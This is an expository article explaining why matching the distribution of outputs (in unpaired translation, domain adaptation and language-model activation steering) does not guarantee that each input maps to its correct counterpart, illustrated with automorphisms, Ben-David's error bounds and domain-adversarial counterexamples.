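# Why matching activation distributions need not preserve the meaning of each input

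## Matching two populations and mapping one input

In machine learning, distribution matching means choosing a function, called a map, that changes each item of one kind of data so that the results, taken together, look like data of another kind. Engineers have used it to turn photographs into cartoons without any examples of a photograph paired with its proper cartoon (unpaired image translation), and to adjust the internal numbers of a language model while it writes (steering). In such cases, the user wants each item to change in the right way. For example, a photograph should become a cartoon of the same person. But the method only requires the whole population of results to match the target, so a map can meet that requirement while getting individual items wrong. *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability* (Shrestha and Fu, 2025) shows portraits that such systems turned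 into cartoons of unrelated people.

### Activations, content and style

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for every token. *ICA Lens* (2026) calls the list at one layer and token position an "activation"; other authors call it a "representation" or "hidden state". In Meta's Llama models the list typically has 4,096 entries, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026). Only the last token's list can draw on the entire text, so researchers often use it to represent the whole text. Each sentence is then a point in a space with 4,096 axes, and a set of sentences is a cloud of points. Steering applies a function to these points while the model runs. For example, *Representation Surgery* (2024) moves activations towards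 those of non-toxic text.

Style is the property that a method is meant to change, and content is everything about the input that should stay the same. The distinction comes from work on text. *Text Style Transfer* (Hu, Lee and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with an invitation to friends, "let's hang out on Sunday afternoon!", and its office version, "We will arrange a meeting on Sunday afternoon." The second sentence is the counterpart of the first because it has the same content in the new style. A collection of texts that lists such pairs is parallel. A non-parallel collection contains casual sentences and formal ones, with no record of which belongs with which. This is the usual situation because pairs are scarce.

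The line between style and content is partly a matter of choice. Researchers routinely treat sentiment as a style, but turning a good review into a bad one changes what the reviewer claims, as Hu and colleagues concede. Formality is easier to separate from content, and steering can change it. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) reports that editing activations shifted formality in nine languages. The examples below therefore turn casual text into formal text.

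### Two sentences, two perfect pairings

Suppose the casual population consists of "Gonna pour tomorrow" and "I'm totally broke", and the formal population consists of "Heavy rain will fall tomorrow" and "I have no funds at present". Each sentence has half the weight of its population. (A steering method would work on the activations of these sentences, but the sentences are easier to read.) The right map sends each casual sentence to the formal sentence with the same meaning. A second map sends "Gonna pour tomorrow" to "I have no funds at present" and "I'm totally broke" to "Heavy rain will fall tomorrow". Both maps produce the same two formal sentences, each with weight one half. Someone who saw only the outputs could confirm that they were formal, grammatical and evenly divided between the two topics, but couldn't tell which map had produced them.

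The mathematical name for "the population of outputs" is the pushforward. Let P be the distribution of the source items, so that P(A) is the share of the source population that lies in a set A, and let T be a map. The pushforward of P by T, written T#P, is given by

T#P(B) = P({x : T(x) ∈ B}) for every set B of possible outputs.

The share of outputs in B is the share of inputs that T sends there. For a finite population, T moves each point to a new position and keeps its weight the same, as Peyré explains in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025). If Q is the distribution of the target items, T matches the two populations exactly when the output distribution T#P equals Q.

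Peyré also gives an equivalent form of the definition, and it shows exactly where the trouble lies. T#P = Q holds if and only if, for every bounded measurement h that one could make on an output,

the average of h(T(x)) over P = the average of h(y) over Q.

The right-hand side does not contain T, so any two maps that match the populations give the same average for every such measurement, whether h is a toxicity score, a sentence length or an indicator for sentences about rain. Distinguishing the two maps requires a measurement that takes the input and the output together, such as whether T(x) is about the same thing as x.

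A coupling is the object that keeps the input and the output together. It is a rule that pairs source points with target points and uses up both populations exactly. For finite populations it is a table of non-negative numbers πᵢⱼ, where πᵢⱼ is the weight that goes from source item i to target item j. Row i must add up to the weight of source item i, and column j to the weight of target item j. For general distributions, a coupling is a joint distribution π of pairs (x, y) that satisfies

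π(x ∈ A) = P(A) and π(y ∈ B) = Q(B) for all sets A and B.

Every map that matches P to Q yields a coupling, which pairs x with T(x). Couplings are more general than maps, since they may split the weight of one source item among several targets. For the four sentences, every possible coupling has this form:

| | formal, rain | formal, money |
|---|---|---|
| casual, rain | s | ½ − s |
| casual, money | ½ − s | s |

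The two populations determine the whole table except for one number, s, which can be anywhere from 0 to ½. At s = ½ the coupling is the right map, and at s = 0 it swaps the topics. At s = ¼ it pairs each casual sentence with a random formal one. The populations match perfectly for every value of s, but the share of sentences that keep their topic is 2s, so it can be anything from none to all.

Larger populations can be matched incorrectly in more ways. Peyré proves that the exact maps between n distinct source points and n distinct target points, all of equal weight, are the one-to-one pairings. There are n! of these (n factorial, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n), so ten sentences allow 3,628,800 pairings and twenty allow about 2.4 billion billion. Only one pairing matches every sentence to its own counterpart. A pairing drawn at random matches any particular sentence correctly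 with probability 1/n, so it matches one sentence correctly on average, however large the population.

Matching a sentence to another on the same topic is a less serious error than matching it to one on a different topic. If ten of the twenty sentences are about weather and ten about money, roughly one in 185,000 ways to pair all twenty keeps every sentence on its topic. Nearly all of those still mix up the details, such as by matching a sentence about tomorrow's storm to one about last week's frost.

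### A normal distribution and its mirror image

One might suspect that the problem comes from the freedom to pair isolated points at will, and that it would vanish for a smooth map between continuous populations. It does not. Let the source be a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1, and the target a normal distribution with mean 3 and variance 1. One can think of x as a single coordinate of an activation. Consider two maps:

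T₁(x) = x + 3 and T₂(x) = 3 − x.

The first map shifts the bell curve three units to the right. The second flips it about zero and then shifts it by the same amount. A linear function of a normal variable is also normal, and 3 − x has mean 3 − 0 = 3 and variance (−1)² × 1 = 1, so both maps match the target distribution exactly.

The maps x + 3 and 3 − x agree only at x = 0, which has probability zero. Their outputs differ by 2|x|, which averages about 1.6 and exceeds the population's standard deviation of 1 for about 62% of inputs. For example, an input at 2 goes to 5 under the first map and to 1 under the second. If low values of x represented weather and high values represented money, and x + 3 were the right map, then 3 − x would send the most weather-like inputs to where the most money-like ones should go.

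Like x + 3, the function 3 − x is smooth and invertible, and it preserves the distance between any two inputs. Its form therefore gives no obvious reason to reject it.

With one coordinate, these are the only two continuous invertible maps that match the distributions. With two coordinates, there are infinitely many. For example, if the source is a round normal cloud centred on zero, rotating it by any angle before shifting it onto the target still gives a match. A rotation in d dimensions has d(d − 1)/2 independent angles, or about 8.4 million for 4,096 dimensions. The ambiguity does not depend on roundness, so it remains for real activations, which do not form a perfectly round cloud.

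### Measure-preserving automorphisms

What makes the second map possible is the flip x → −x, which sends almost every point somewhere else and leaves the source distribution as it was. Such a map is a measure-preserving automorphism of P: an invertible map m from the source space to itself with

m#P = P.

The identity map leaves the distribution unchanged. For a normal distribution with any mean μ, so does the reflection m(x) = 2μ − x. *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* (Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues, 2026) uses this reflection as its example. In the finite example, swapping the two casual sentences also preserves the distribution because they have equal weight.

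Now let g be the right map, the one that sends each source item to its counterpart, and suppose that g#P = Q. Write g∘m for the map that applies m first and g second. Then

(g∘m)#P = g#(m#P) = g#P = Q.

So g∘m also matches the two populations perfectly. For example, if g(x) = x + 3 and m(x) = −x, then g∘m maps x to 3 − x. Here m replaces each input with another member of the source population, and g then maps that member to its counterpart. Shrestha and colleagues illustrate this with images of handwritten digits as the source population and rotated digits as the target, where a 4 can be mapped to a rotated 3.

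The reverse also holds, so this construction produces every wrong answer among the invertible maps. In *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space*, a study of unpaired image translation, Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020) proved that any two exact invertible solutions differ by exactly one automorphism. If g is the right map and T is a rival, sending x across with T and back with g⁻¹ gives the source item whose correct counterpart is T(x). This round trip, g⁻¹∘T, is the automorphism. For the bell curves, it gives (3 − x) − 3 = −x. The number of perfect invertible matches therefore equals the number of automorphisms of the source, which is again n! for n equally weighted points.

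Even a population with no visible symmetry can be rearranged without changing its distribution. The general recipe in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) is to transform the distribution into a rotationally symmetric normal one, rotate that, and transform back. In one dimension, a flip replaces the rotation and the recipe exchanges ranks, so the item at the 10th percentile trades places with the item at the 90th. For the exponential distribution with mean 1, which is highest at zero and trails off to the right, the rank-exchanging map is m(x) = −ln(1 − e⁻ˣ). It leaves the distribution unchanged but sends 0.1 to about 2.35 and 3 to about 0.05.

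Moriakov and colleagues show that, under very weak technical conditions, a distribution has an automorphism other than the identity if it has a continuous part or contains two separate points of equal weight. The exceptions are populations made up entirely of isolated points with different weights. For example, if "Gonna pour tomorrow" made up 60% of the casual population and "I'm totally broke" 40%, and the formal sentences had the same proportions, then swapping the topics would make the proportions no longer match.

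Some automorphisms are harmless. One that only swaps near-identical remarks about rain would leave the content almost intact, and a user might never notice. But the equation T#P = Q holds whether the automorphism is harmless or ruinous. A training procedure may well favour some of these maps, but that preference comes from the procedure and has to be justified separately. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) makes the related observation that, in language models, the two distributions of activations do not determine how activations should move from one to the other.

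The argument so far assumes that every source item has a single counterpart and that the two populations contain the same content in the same proportions. Real text is looser, since a casual remark usually has several acceptable formal versions. Even under these favourable conditions, an exact match establishes only that the map is g∘m for some unknown m. What besides matched distributions is needed for each input to reach its own counterpart?

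## The first error bounds and impossibility theorems, 2006 to 2013

Researchers first worked out what matched populations can guarantee in domain adaptation, a simpler problem than mapping sentences. An engineer trains a classifier on labelled examples from one population, the source domain, and uses it on a second, the target domain, from which there are only unlabelled examples. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a spam filter that learns from the mail of existing users and then has to work for a new user. The filter only has to get each message's label right, spam or genuine, but even this one bit of content is hard to guarantee.

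### Covariate, label and conditional shift

Suppose the filter uses a single feature, whether an email contains a link. In the source mail, 20% of emails are spam. Links appear in 80% of the spam and 10% of the genuine mail, and so in 24% of all emails. In the new user's mail, 45% of emails contain a link. Nobody has labelled that mail, so the engineer knows nothing else about it. Three kinds of change could explain the figure:

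- Under covariate shift, the inputs are distributed differently in the two domains, but the same input has the same label in both (or the same probability of each label, if the input doesn't settle it). Here links have become more common, and two thirds of the emails that contain one are still spam.
- Under label shift, the proportions of the labels differ, while each class looks as it did before. Here spam has risen to 50% of the mail.
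- Under conditional shift, the inputs that carry a given label are distributed differently. Here spam is still 20% of the mail, but links now appear in 85% of spam and 35% of genuine emails.

| | Spam among all mail | Links among spam | Links among genuine mail | Spam among mail with links | Spam among mail without links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 20% | 80% | 10% | 67% | 5% |
| Target, covariate shift | 33% | 91% | 22% | 67% | 5% |
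| Target, label shift | 50% | 80% | 10% | 89% | 18% |
| Target, conditional shift | 20% | 85% | 35% | 38% | 5% |

A filter that blocks every email with a link misjudges 12% of the source mail. On the new mail it misjudges 18% under covariate shift, 15% under label shift and 31% under conditional shift. In the last case the user would do better with no filter, because only the 20% of emails that are spam would be misjudged. The unlabelled mail is the same in all three cases, so no analysis of it could show which error rate applies. An assumption about the kind of shift can determine the rate. For instance, if the engineer knows that only the label proportions have changed, then half the new mail must be spam, because no other share would produce links in 45% of emails.

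### A bound on the target error

In 2006, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, published a bound on the error in the target domain that needs no assumption about the kind of shift. Let H be the set of classifiers from which the training algorithm chooses. In the 2010 version, and leaving out a correction for finite samples, every classifier h in H satisfies

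ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

Here ε_T(h) is the target error, the share of target inputs that h labels wrongly, and ε_S(h) is the source error, which the engineer can estimate from the labelled examples.

The divergence d(S, T) uses the classifiers in H to measure how differently the source and target inputs are distributed. Any two of these classifiers disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs. Half the divergence is the largest gap between these two fractions across all pairs in H. In the email example, this gap is 0.21, because a filter that blocks links and a filter that blocks nothing disagree on 24% of the source mail and 45% of the target mail.

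The divergence can be estimated without labels by training another classifier to distinguish source inputs from target inputs. If the best such classifier errs on a share e of a sample that contains equal numbers of both, the estimate of half the divergence is 1 − 2e. This is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 1 when it separates the domains perfectly. Ben-David and colleagues tried a simple linear version on Amazon reviews of five types of product. The estimates correlated well with the loss from training on one type and testing on another, but they were sometimes useless as numerical guarantees. With clothing as the target and books or DVDs as the source, the estimate alone was well over one half, which is the error rate of a coin toss.

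The remaining term, λ, is the joint error of the best single classifier for both domains:

λ = the minimum over h in H of ε_S(h) + ε_T(h).

It enters through a short proof. Let h* be the classifier that achieves the minimum. Wherever h mislabels a target input, either h* mislabels it too or the two disagree, so

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + P_T(h ≠ h*).

By the definition of the divergence, moving the disagreement from the target to the source costs at most half of d:

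P_T(h ≠ h*) ≤ P_S(h ≠ h*) + ½ d(S, T).

When h and h* disagree on a source input, at least one of them is wrong, so P_S(h ≠ h*) ≤ ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Adding the three inequalities gives the bound, where λ is the sum of h*'s source and target errors.

For the link filter, the source error and half the divergence add up to 33% under all three kinds of shift. The joint error, λ, is 30% under covariate shift, 27% under label shift and 40% under conditional shift. The bound is therefore very loose here, but only λ distinguishes one kind of shift from another.

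Measuring λ requires target labels, because it involves measuring how often h* is wrong on the target. Ben-David and colleagues point out that an engineer with enough target labels to do this accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier. In their experiments they treated λ as negligible, reasoning that one classifier with positive weights for words of praise and negative weights for words of complaint should work for any product. That is a sensible judgement, but it depends on knowing what reviews are like. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) lists the joint error as the "nonestimable term". Later methods trained networks adversarially to make source and target features indistinguishable, which reduced the divergence but did not control λ.

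### Why a cleverer algorithm does not help

The bound holds even for an algorithm that ignores the target data while it trains. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that using unlabelled target inputs does not remove the need for a small joint error, λ. They considered every algorithm that receives labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples, and asked which assumptions guarantee a good target classifier. Covariate shift with a small divergence is not enough, nor is covariate shift with a small joint error. A small divergence with a small joint error is enough, by the bound, and covariate shift then adds nothing.

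The construction for covariate shift with a small divergence uses 2,000 equally spaced points on a line. The source is uniform over the odd-numbered points, which all have label 0, and the target is uniform over the even-numbered points. H consists of the threshold classifiers, which assign 1 to everything left of some cut-off and 0 to the rest. Two thresholds disagree only on the interval between their cut-offs. Odd and even points alternate, so their counts in any interval differ by at most one, and half the divergence is at most 0.001.

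The even points in the target could all have label 0 or all have label 1. The classifier learned from the source is perfect in the first case and wrong almost everywhere in the second. Covariate shift holds in both cases, since no point has different labels in the two domains. An algorithm also receives the same data in both, namely odd points with label 0 and even points with no label. Whatever classifier it produces, each even point is misclassified under exactly one of the labellings, so the two error rates add up to 1 and at least one of them is one half or more. More generally, the theorem shows that for every algorithm and every sample size, there is a labelling for which the target error is at least one half, with probability at least one half. The two cases differ in λ, which is 0 in the first and 0.999 in the second.

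This is the same ambiguity as in the swapped sentences, and more data of the same kind will never resolve it. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, give the general principle that target labels are not identifiable if two classifiers are consistent with the source data, the target inputs and all the assumptions but predict different target labels.

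To combine covariate shift with a small joint error, the example has to put the target where the source has little probability mass. The source is spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, with label 1 up to 0.97, label 0 from there to 0.99, and label 1 in the last hundredth. All the target points lie in that last hundredth, alternating with source points as before, and they may all have label 1 or all have label 0. If they have label 1, a classifier that always answers 1 gets them all right and misjudges 2% of the source. If they have label 0, a classifier that answers 1 up to 0.97 and 0 above it gets them all right and misjudges 1% of the source. The joint error is small either way, but a learner again cannot tell from the data which case holds.

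Source and target share no points in these constructions, which may seem unfair, but Ben-David and colleagues say that giving every missing point some very small weight would not change the phenomenon.

Their paper also tests reweighting, a popular remedy that is itself a kind of distribution matching. Each labelled source example gets a weight, chosen so that the weighted source inputs are distributed like the target inputs. The source here is the same as before but without the alternating points, so it is uniform from 0 to 1, and the target is uniform over the last hundredth of that range. The best threshold for the unweighted source is at 0.97, which assigns 0 to the whole target. Reweighting concentrates on the source examples in the last hundredth, which have label 1, so the resulting classifier assigns 1 to the whole target. The input distributions match equally well whatever the target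 labels are, but reweighting takes the error from 100% to nearly zero if those labels are 1, and from zero to nearly 100% if they are 0.

### How many examples overlap requires

Reweighting failed in the example where covariate shift did not hold. If it does hold and the source covers the target well, adaptation is possible in principle. *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, 2012) explains that, under covariate shift, if every input is at least half as probable in the source as in the target, no classifier's target error can exceed twice its source error. A classifier with very low source error therefore has very low target error too.

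But the source task may be far too complicated to learn almost perfectly. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, showed how many examples an algorithm might then need. Let the source be uniform over a finite set X of inputs, split arbitrarily into a half with label 0 and a half with label 1. The target is uniform over one of the halves, so all its inputs have the same label, and the algorithm has only to find out which. It can do so once the same input turns up in both samples. If X is large, this takes a long time, for the same reason that a small group of people rarely includes two with the same birthday. Suppose the algorithm must achieve an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, where ε + δ < ½. Then the number s of labelled source examples and the number t of unlabelled target examples must satisfy

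s + t ≥ √((1 − 2(ε + δ)) |X|).

If 100 yes-or-no features describe each input and ε and δ are both 0.1, the total is about 870 trillion examples. The paper also shows that in certain settings nearly all of these can be unlabelled target inputs, which are usually easy to collect, and the labelled sample can be of ordinary size.

*PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (2018) objects that this shows only one subclass of adaptation problems to be hard, because the task in the proof is hard to learn even without any shift. The objection seems right, since an arbitrary split has no pattern to learn, whereas similar inputs in real data tend to share a label. For that case, Ben-David gives a guarantee, under covariate shift and sufficient overlap, for giving each target input the label of its nearest source example. However, part of the error bound shrinks only in proportion to m^(−1/(d+1)),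 where m is the number of source examples and d the number of dimensions. In ten dimensions, halving that part takes 2,048 times as many examples.

Mansouri and Ben-David (2025), in *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, studied a related problem in which only positive examples have labels and their distribution shifts. In that problem, the number of examples needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, even when the classes keep a minimum distance from each other.

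### Classes that only move and stretch

All these results allow any target labels consistent with their assumptions. *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (2013) instead restricts how each class may change. The paper covers label shift (which it calls "target shift"), conditional shift, and the two together, and uses causal knowledge to decide which applies. For example, a disease causes its symptoms, so an epidemic changes the proportion of patients who have the disease but may leave the symptoms unchanged among those with it and those without it.

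For conditional shift, the paper's model lets each class change only in location and scale. With a single feature, a source value x in class y becomes

a_y x + b_y,

where the scale a_y is positive and b_y is the change in location. To fit the model, one transforms the labelled source examples class by class, mixes the classes in the right proportions and adjusts the numbers a_y and b_y until the mixture has the same distribution as the unlabelled target. The transformed examples keep their labels, so an ordinary classifier can then learn from them. The method still works by matching distributions, but it searches over a handful of numbers and not over every possible map.

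Suppose that both classes in the source are normal with standard deviation 1. Class A has mean 0 and makes up 70% of the population, and class B has mean 4 and makes up 30%. The unlabelled target has two humps: 70% of it is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and 30% is normal with mean 7 and standard deviation 2. If the class proportions have not changed, the larger hump must be class A and the smaller one class B. The transformation from source to target is then x + 1 for class A and 2x − 1 for class B.

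If the proportions may have changed as well, a second solution also fits the target distribution exactly. Class A could have moved to the smaller hump by 2x + 7, and class B to the larger by x − 3, with class A now at 30% and class B at 70%. This solution reverses every label. The location-scale assumption is therefore not enough by itself. Either the engineer must know the proportions, and they must be unequal, or the classes must differ in shape so that no shift and stretch can turn one into the other. A skewed class and a symmetric class meet that requirement, but two normal classes never do.

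Real features may also change in more complicated ways. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues note in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) that corrections of this kind depend on the changes following a parametric family, a formula with a fixed set of adjustable numbers. Gong, Zhang and colleagues relaxed this requirement in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Transferable Components* (2016), where only some components of the features have to follow the location-scale model.

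A map can also give each hump the right label without matching each item to its counterpart. In the example, the mirror-image map 15 − 2x sends class B to the same hump as 2x − 1 does, but with the items in reverse order. A classifier trained on either version would learn the same thing, because every item in the hump has the same label. Only the assumption that scales are positive rules out the mirror image.

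## Aligned features that reverse the labels, 2014 to 2024

The location-scale model takes the features as given and limits how each class may change. A neural network learns its own features, so engineers could instead train it until source and target inputs produced features with the same distribution, known as an invariant representation. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) described a simple way to do this, and *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) developed it into a general method, the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN). The bound of Ben-David and colleagues motivated this approach. If the feature distributions match and the classifier makes few mistakes on the source, it should make few on the target, as long as the joint error λ is small.

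### How domain-adversarial training works

A DANN has three parts. The feature extractor g turns an input x into a list of numbers z = g(x), which are the activations of a hidden layer. The label predictor h turns z into a label. The domain classifier also receives z, and estimates the probability that the input came from the source. One step of training goes like this:

1. The network computes features for a batch of inputs, half of them labelled source inputs and half unlabelled target inputs.
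2. The label predictor labels the source half. Its mistakes give the label loss, L_y.
3. The domain classifier guesses the domain of every input in the batch. Its mistakes give the domain loss, L_d.
4. Training adjusts the label predictor to lower L_y, the domain classifier to lower L_d, and the feature extractor to lower L_y − αL_d, where α is a positive weight.

Because of the minus sign, the extractor improves its score by producing features that help predict the label and make the domain harder to predict. Ganin and colleagues implement this with a "gradient reversal layer" between the extractor and the domain classifier. The layer passes features forward unchanged, but when training computes how each parameter should change, it flips the sign of the gradient from the domain classifier. Training is otherwise ordinary. The weight α starts at 0 and rises towards 1, so the domain classifier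 has little influence while its predictions are still poor.

The domain classifier does the same job as the one that Ben-David and colleagues used to estimate the divergence.

Ganin and colleagues tested the method on several pairs of image collections. MNIST has handwritten digits, MNIST-M has the same digits blended into colour photographs, SVHN has house numbers from street photographs, and GTSRB has photographs of traffic signs.

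| Source | Target | Accuracy without adaptation | Accuracy with DANN | Accuracy after training on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | MNIST-M | 52.25% | 76.66% | 95.96% |
| Synthetic numbers | SVHN | 86.74% | 91.09% | 92.20% |
| SVHN | MNIST | 54.90% | 73.85% | 99.42% |
| Synthetic signs | GTSRB | 79.00% | 88.65% | 99.80% |

These are large gains for a method that uses no target labels. But when adapting from MNIST to SVHN, the reverse of the third row, accuracy stayed at about 25%, no better than without adaptation.

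The results on Amazon reviews are harder to reconcile with the idea that similar features are what matters. Across twelve pairs of product types, DANN's average accuracy was 76.3%, against 76.1% for the same network without the domain classifier. Learning features by reconstructing reviews from corrupted copies raised the accuracy of the network without the domain classifier to 80.3%, yet those features made the product types easier to tell apart than the raw data did. Ganin and colleagues remark that this seems to contradict the theory, but strictly it does not, because the divergence is only one term in an upper bound and the other terms may have fallen. Adding DANN to these features reduced the divergence and raised the average to 81.3%, so alignment helped a little in that case.

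Like the bound, the method relies on some classifier doing well on both domains, but the training objective does not ensure that such a classifier still exists after the features change.

### A perfect match with every label wrong

An extractor that outputs the same number for every input makes the features match perfectly, but it also destroys the information about the labels, and this failure would show up as high source error. Zhao and colleagues therefore looked for a case in which the features match and the source error is zero, but the target error is still large.

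The source distribution is uniform on the interval from −1 to 0, and the target distribution is uniform on the interval from 1 to 2. Source labels are 0 up to −½ and 1 above it. Target labels are 1 below 3/2 and 0 from there on. A classifier that assigns 1 between −½ and 3/2, and 0 elsewhere, labels every point in both domains correctly.

Now let the feature extractor shift both domains onto the interval from 0 to 1:

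g(x) = x + 1 for x ≤ 0, and g(x) = x − 1 for x > 0.

| | Inputs | Label | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source, left half | −1 to −½ | 0 | 0 to ½ |
| Source, right half | −½ to 0 | 1 | ½ to 1 |
| Target, left half | 1 to 3/2 | 1 | 0 to ½ |
| Target, right half | 3/2 to 2 | 0 | ½ to 1 |

The features are uniform on (0, 1) in both domains, so no domain classifier could do better than guess. But at every position the source label and the target label are opposites. For example, the source input −0.2 and the target input 1.8 both have the feature 0.8, and their labels are 1 and 0. Whatever a classifier answers at 0.8, it is right in one domain and wrong in the other. So for every classifier h,

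ε_S(h∘g) + ε_T(h∘g) = 1.

As a DANN approached this solution, its source error would fall to zero and its target error would rise to 100%.

The bound of Ben-David and colleagues still holds. Let H be the set of classifiers that assign 1 to a single interval. Before the shift, the best source error and the joint error λ are both 0, but half the divergence is 1, because two such classifiers can disagree on the whole source and agree on the whole target. After the shift, half the divergence is 0 and λ is 1. The bound on the target error is 1 both times. Matching the features only replaces a large divergence, which the engineer can estimate, with a large λ, which requires target labels to estimate.

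Suppose instead that the extractor sends x to x + 1 in the source, as before, but to 2 − x in the target. The target features are again uniform on (0, 1), and now every label agrees with the source. The two extractors differ only by the reflection z → 1 − z of the target features, which leaves the uniform distribution unchanged. The earlier example with two normal distributions used the same kind of reflection, but here the reflection also reverses a label.

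Zhao and colleagues also proved an upper bound without λ. Write f_S and f_T for the true labelling rules of the two domains. Then

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d(S, T) + min{E_S|f_S − f_T|, E_T|f_S − f_T|},

where d is a divergence similar to the earlier one and E_S and E_T are averages over the source and the target. The last term is the share of inputs on which the two rules disagree, in whichever domain that share is smaller. This is easier to interpret than λ, since it does not depend on the choice of H, but measuring it takes target labels too. For the matched features in the example it equals 1.

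The last term vanishes under covariate shift, but covariate shift in the inputs doesn't guarantee covariate shift in the features, so matching distributions may not be enough. In the example, the feature 0.8 has two different labels even though no input does.

### What the features leave out

Johansson and colleagues independently made the same observation and traced it to lost information. Any classifier h on the features defines a classifier h(g(x)) on the inputs, but some classifiers on the inputs may have no equivalent on the features, because g may merge inputs that should stay distinct. This restriction can only lower the divergence and raise λ. Only an invertible extractor is guaranteed to preserve covariate shift for all distributions.

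The extractor in the counterexample may look contrived, since it cuts the line in two and shifts the pieces in opposite directions. Johansson and colleagues give an example with a simpler extractor. The inputs are points in a square centred on zero, labelled 1 in the upper half and 0 in the lower half. The source fills the upper left and lower right quarters evenly, and the target fills the other two. The extractor keeps one coordinate and drops the other.

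If the features keep only the vertical coordinate, they are uniform from −1 to 1 in both domains, and the rule "1 if positive" is always right. If they keep only the horizontal coordinate, they are again uniform in both domains, but the rule "1 if negative" is right on the whole source and wrong on the whole target. Both choices give zero source error and match the feature distributions exactly.

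Suppose the vertical coordinate represents the animal in a photograph and the horizontal coordinate represents the background. Cows stand on grass and camels on sand in the source photographs, and the backgrounds are swapped in the target photographs. A network that learned to recognise grass would pass every available test but would label every target cow a camel.

In this example, covariate shift holds and an invariant representation supports a perfect classifier. Johansson and colleagues stress that these two assumptions together are not enough. The target lies where the source has no examples, as with the odd and even points on a line.

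### A lower bound from the label proportions

In both examples, half of each domain has label 1. When this proportion differs between domains, exact matching forces errors whichever extractor the network learns. Suppose that 50% of the source and 90% of the target have label 1. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, the classifier predicts label 1 for the same share r of inputs in each. It must therefore misclassify at least |r − 0.5| of the source and at least |0.9 − r| of the target, so the two error rates add up to at least 0.4.

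Zhao and colleagues proved a more general result that also covers imperfect matches. It uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions P and Q with their average M = (P + Q)/2:

D_JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M).

Here KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average, over the first distribution, of the logarithm of the first distribution's probability divided by the second's. With base-2 logarithms, D_JS is 0 for identical distributions and 1 bit for distributions that do not overlap. Its square root, d_JS, behaves like a distance in that the d_JS between two distributions is never more than the sum of their d_JS values to a third.

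Let Y be the true labels, Ŷ the predicted labels and Z the features, with a subscript for the domain. The proof has four steps:

1. Go from the true source labels to the true target labels by way of the predictions: d_JS(Y_S, Y_T) ≤ d_JS(Y_S, Ŷ_S) + d_JS(Ŷ_S, Ŷ_T) + d_JS(Ŷ_T, Y_T).
2. The predictions depend only on the features, and processing cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. So d_JS(Ŷ_S, Ŷ_T) ≤ d_JS(Z_S, Z_T).
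3. True and predicted labels can differ in distribution only as far as the classifier makes mistakes. In each domain, d_JS(Y, Ŷ) ≤ √ε.
4. Together these give √ε_S + √ε_T ≥ d_JS(Y_S, Y_T) − d_JS(Z_S, Z_T). Since (a + b)² ≤ 2(a² + b²), squaring both sides gives the theorem.

Provided that the labels differ at least as much as the features do,

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ [d_JS(Y_S, Y_T) − d_JS(Z_S, Z_T)]².

If 50% of the labels are positive in one domain and 90% in the other, the average distribution has 70% positives. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two label distributions is about 0.147 bits, and its square root is about 0.383. If the feature distributions match exactly, the errors on the two domains must add up to at least half the divergence, or about 0.073. This bound falls as the feature distributions move apart, and it reaches zero when the distance between them is also 0.383.

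The theorem's bound of 0.073 is much smaller than the 0.4 from counting predictions, so it is far from tight here. Counting also gives a bound when the match is imperfect. The errors then add up to at least the difference in the proportion of positive labels, minus the largest difference between the probabilities that the two feature distributions give to the same set. The theorem does establish that when the label proportions differ, a closer match between the features raises the lower bound on the combined error.

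However, this lower bound does not rule out reversed labels. In the counterexample, both domains have 50% positives, so the distance between their label distributions is zero and so is the bound, although the true combined error is 1. Zhao and colleagues point this out. A bound of zero means only that the label proportions do not force any errors.

Some methods use separate extractors for the two domains, which gives them more freedom to find a good match. Zhao and colleagues show in a corollary that the same lower bound still applies, because the proof does not require both domains' features to come from the same function. The corollary is also the version relevant to steering, which changes the activations of only one population.

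### Covering the target instead of matching it

The lower bound applies to matched features, and matching may be unnecessary. Suppose that in both domains, positive reviews always fall in one region of the feature space and negative reviews in another, but 50% of source reviews are positive and 90% of target reviews are. A classifier trained on the source alone makes no mistakes in either domain. Forcing the features to match would raise the combined error from zero to at least 0.4.

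Johansson and colleagues therefore argue that domain invariance is often too strict a requirement. A learner needs source examples wherever there are target inputs. They define a point as lacking support if its source density p is below a threshold ε and its target density q is at least p. Their "support sufficiency divergence" is the total target probability of these points minus their total source probability. It is zero when the two distributions are equal, but can also be zero when they are very different.

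They illustrate this with two problems. In the first, the source covers the whole target but has a different shape. In the second, part of the target lies where the source has almost nothing. With a threshold of 0.2, the support divergence is 0 for the first problem and 0.33 for the second. The maximum mean discrepancy, a standard distance between distributions, is lower for the second problem, even though that problem cannot be solved from the data. On a benchmark where the domains partly overlapped and had different label proportions, training on source labels alone often did better than learning invariant features.

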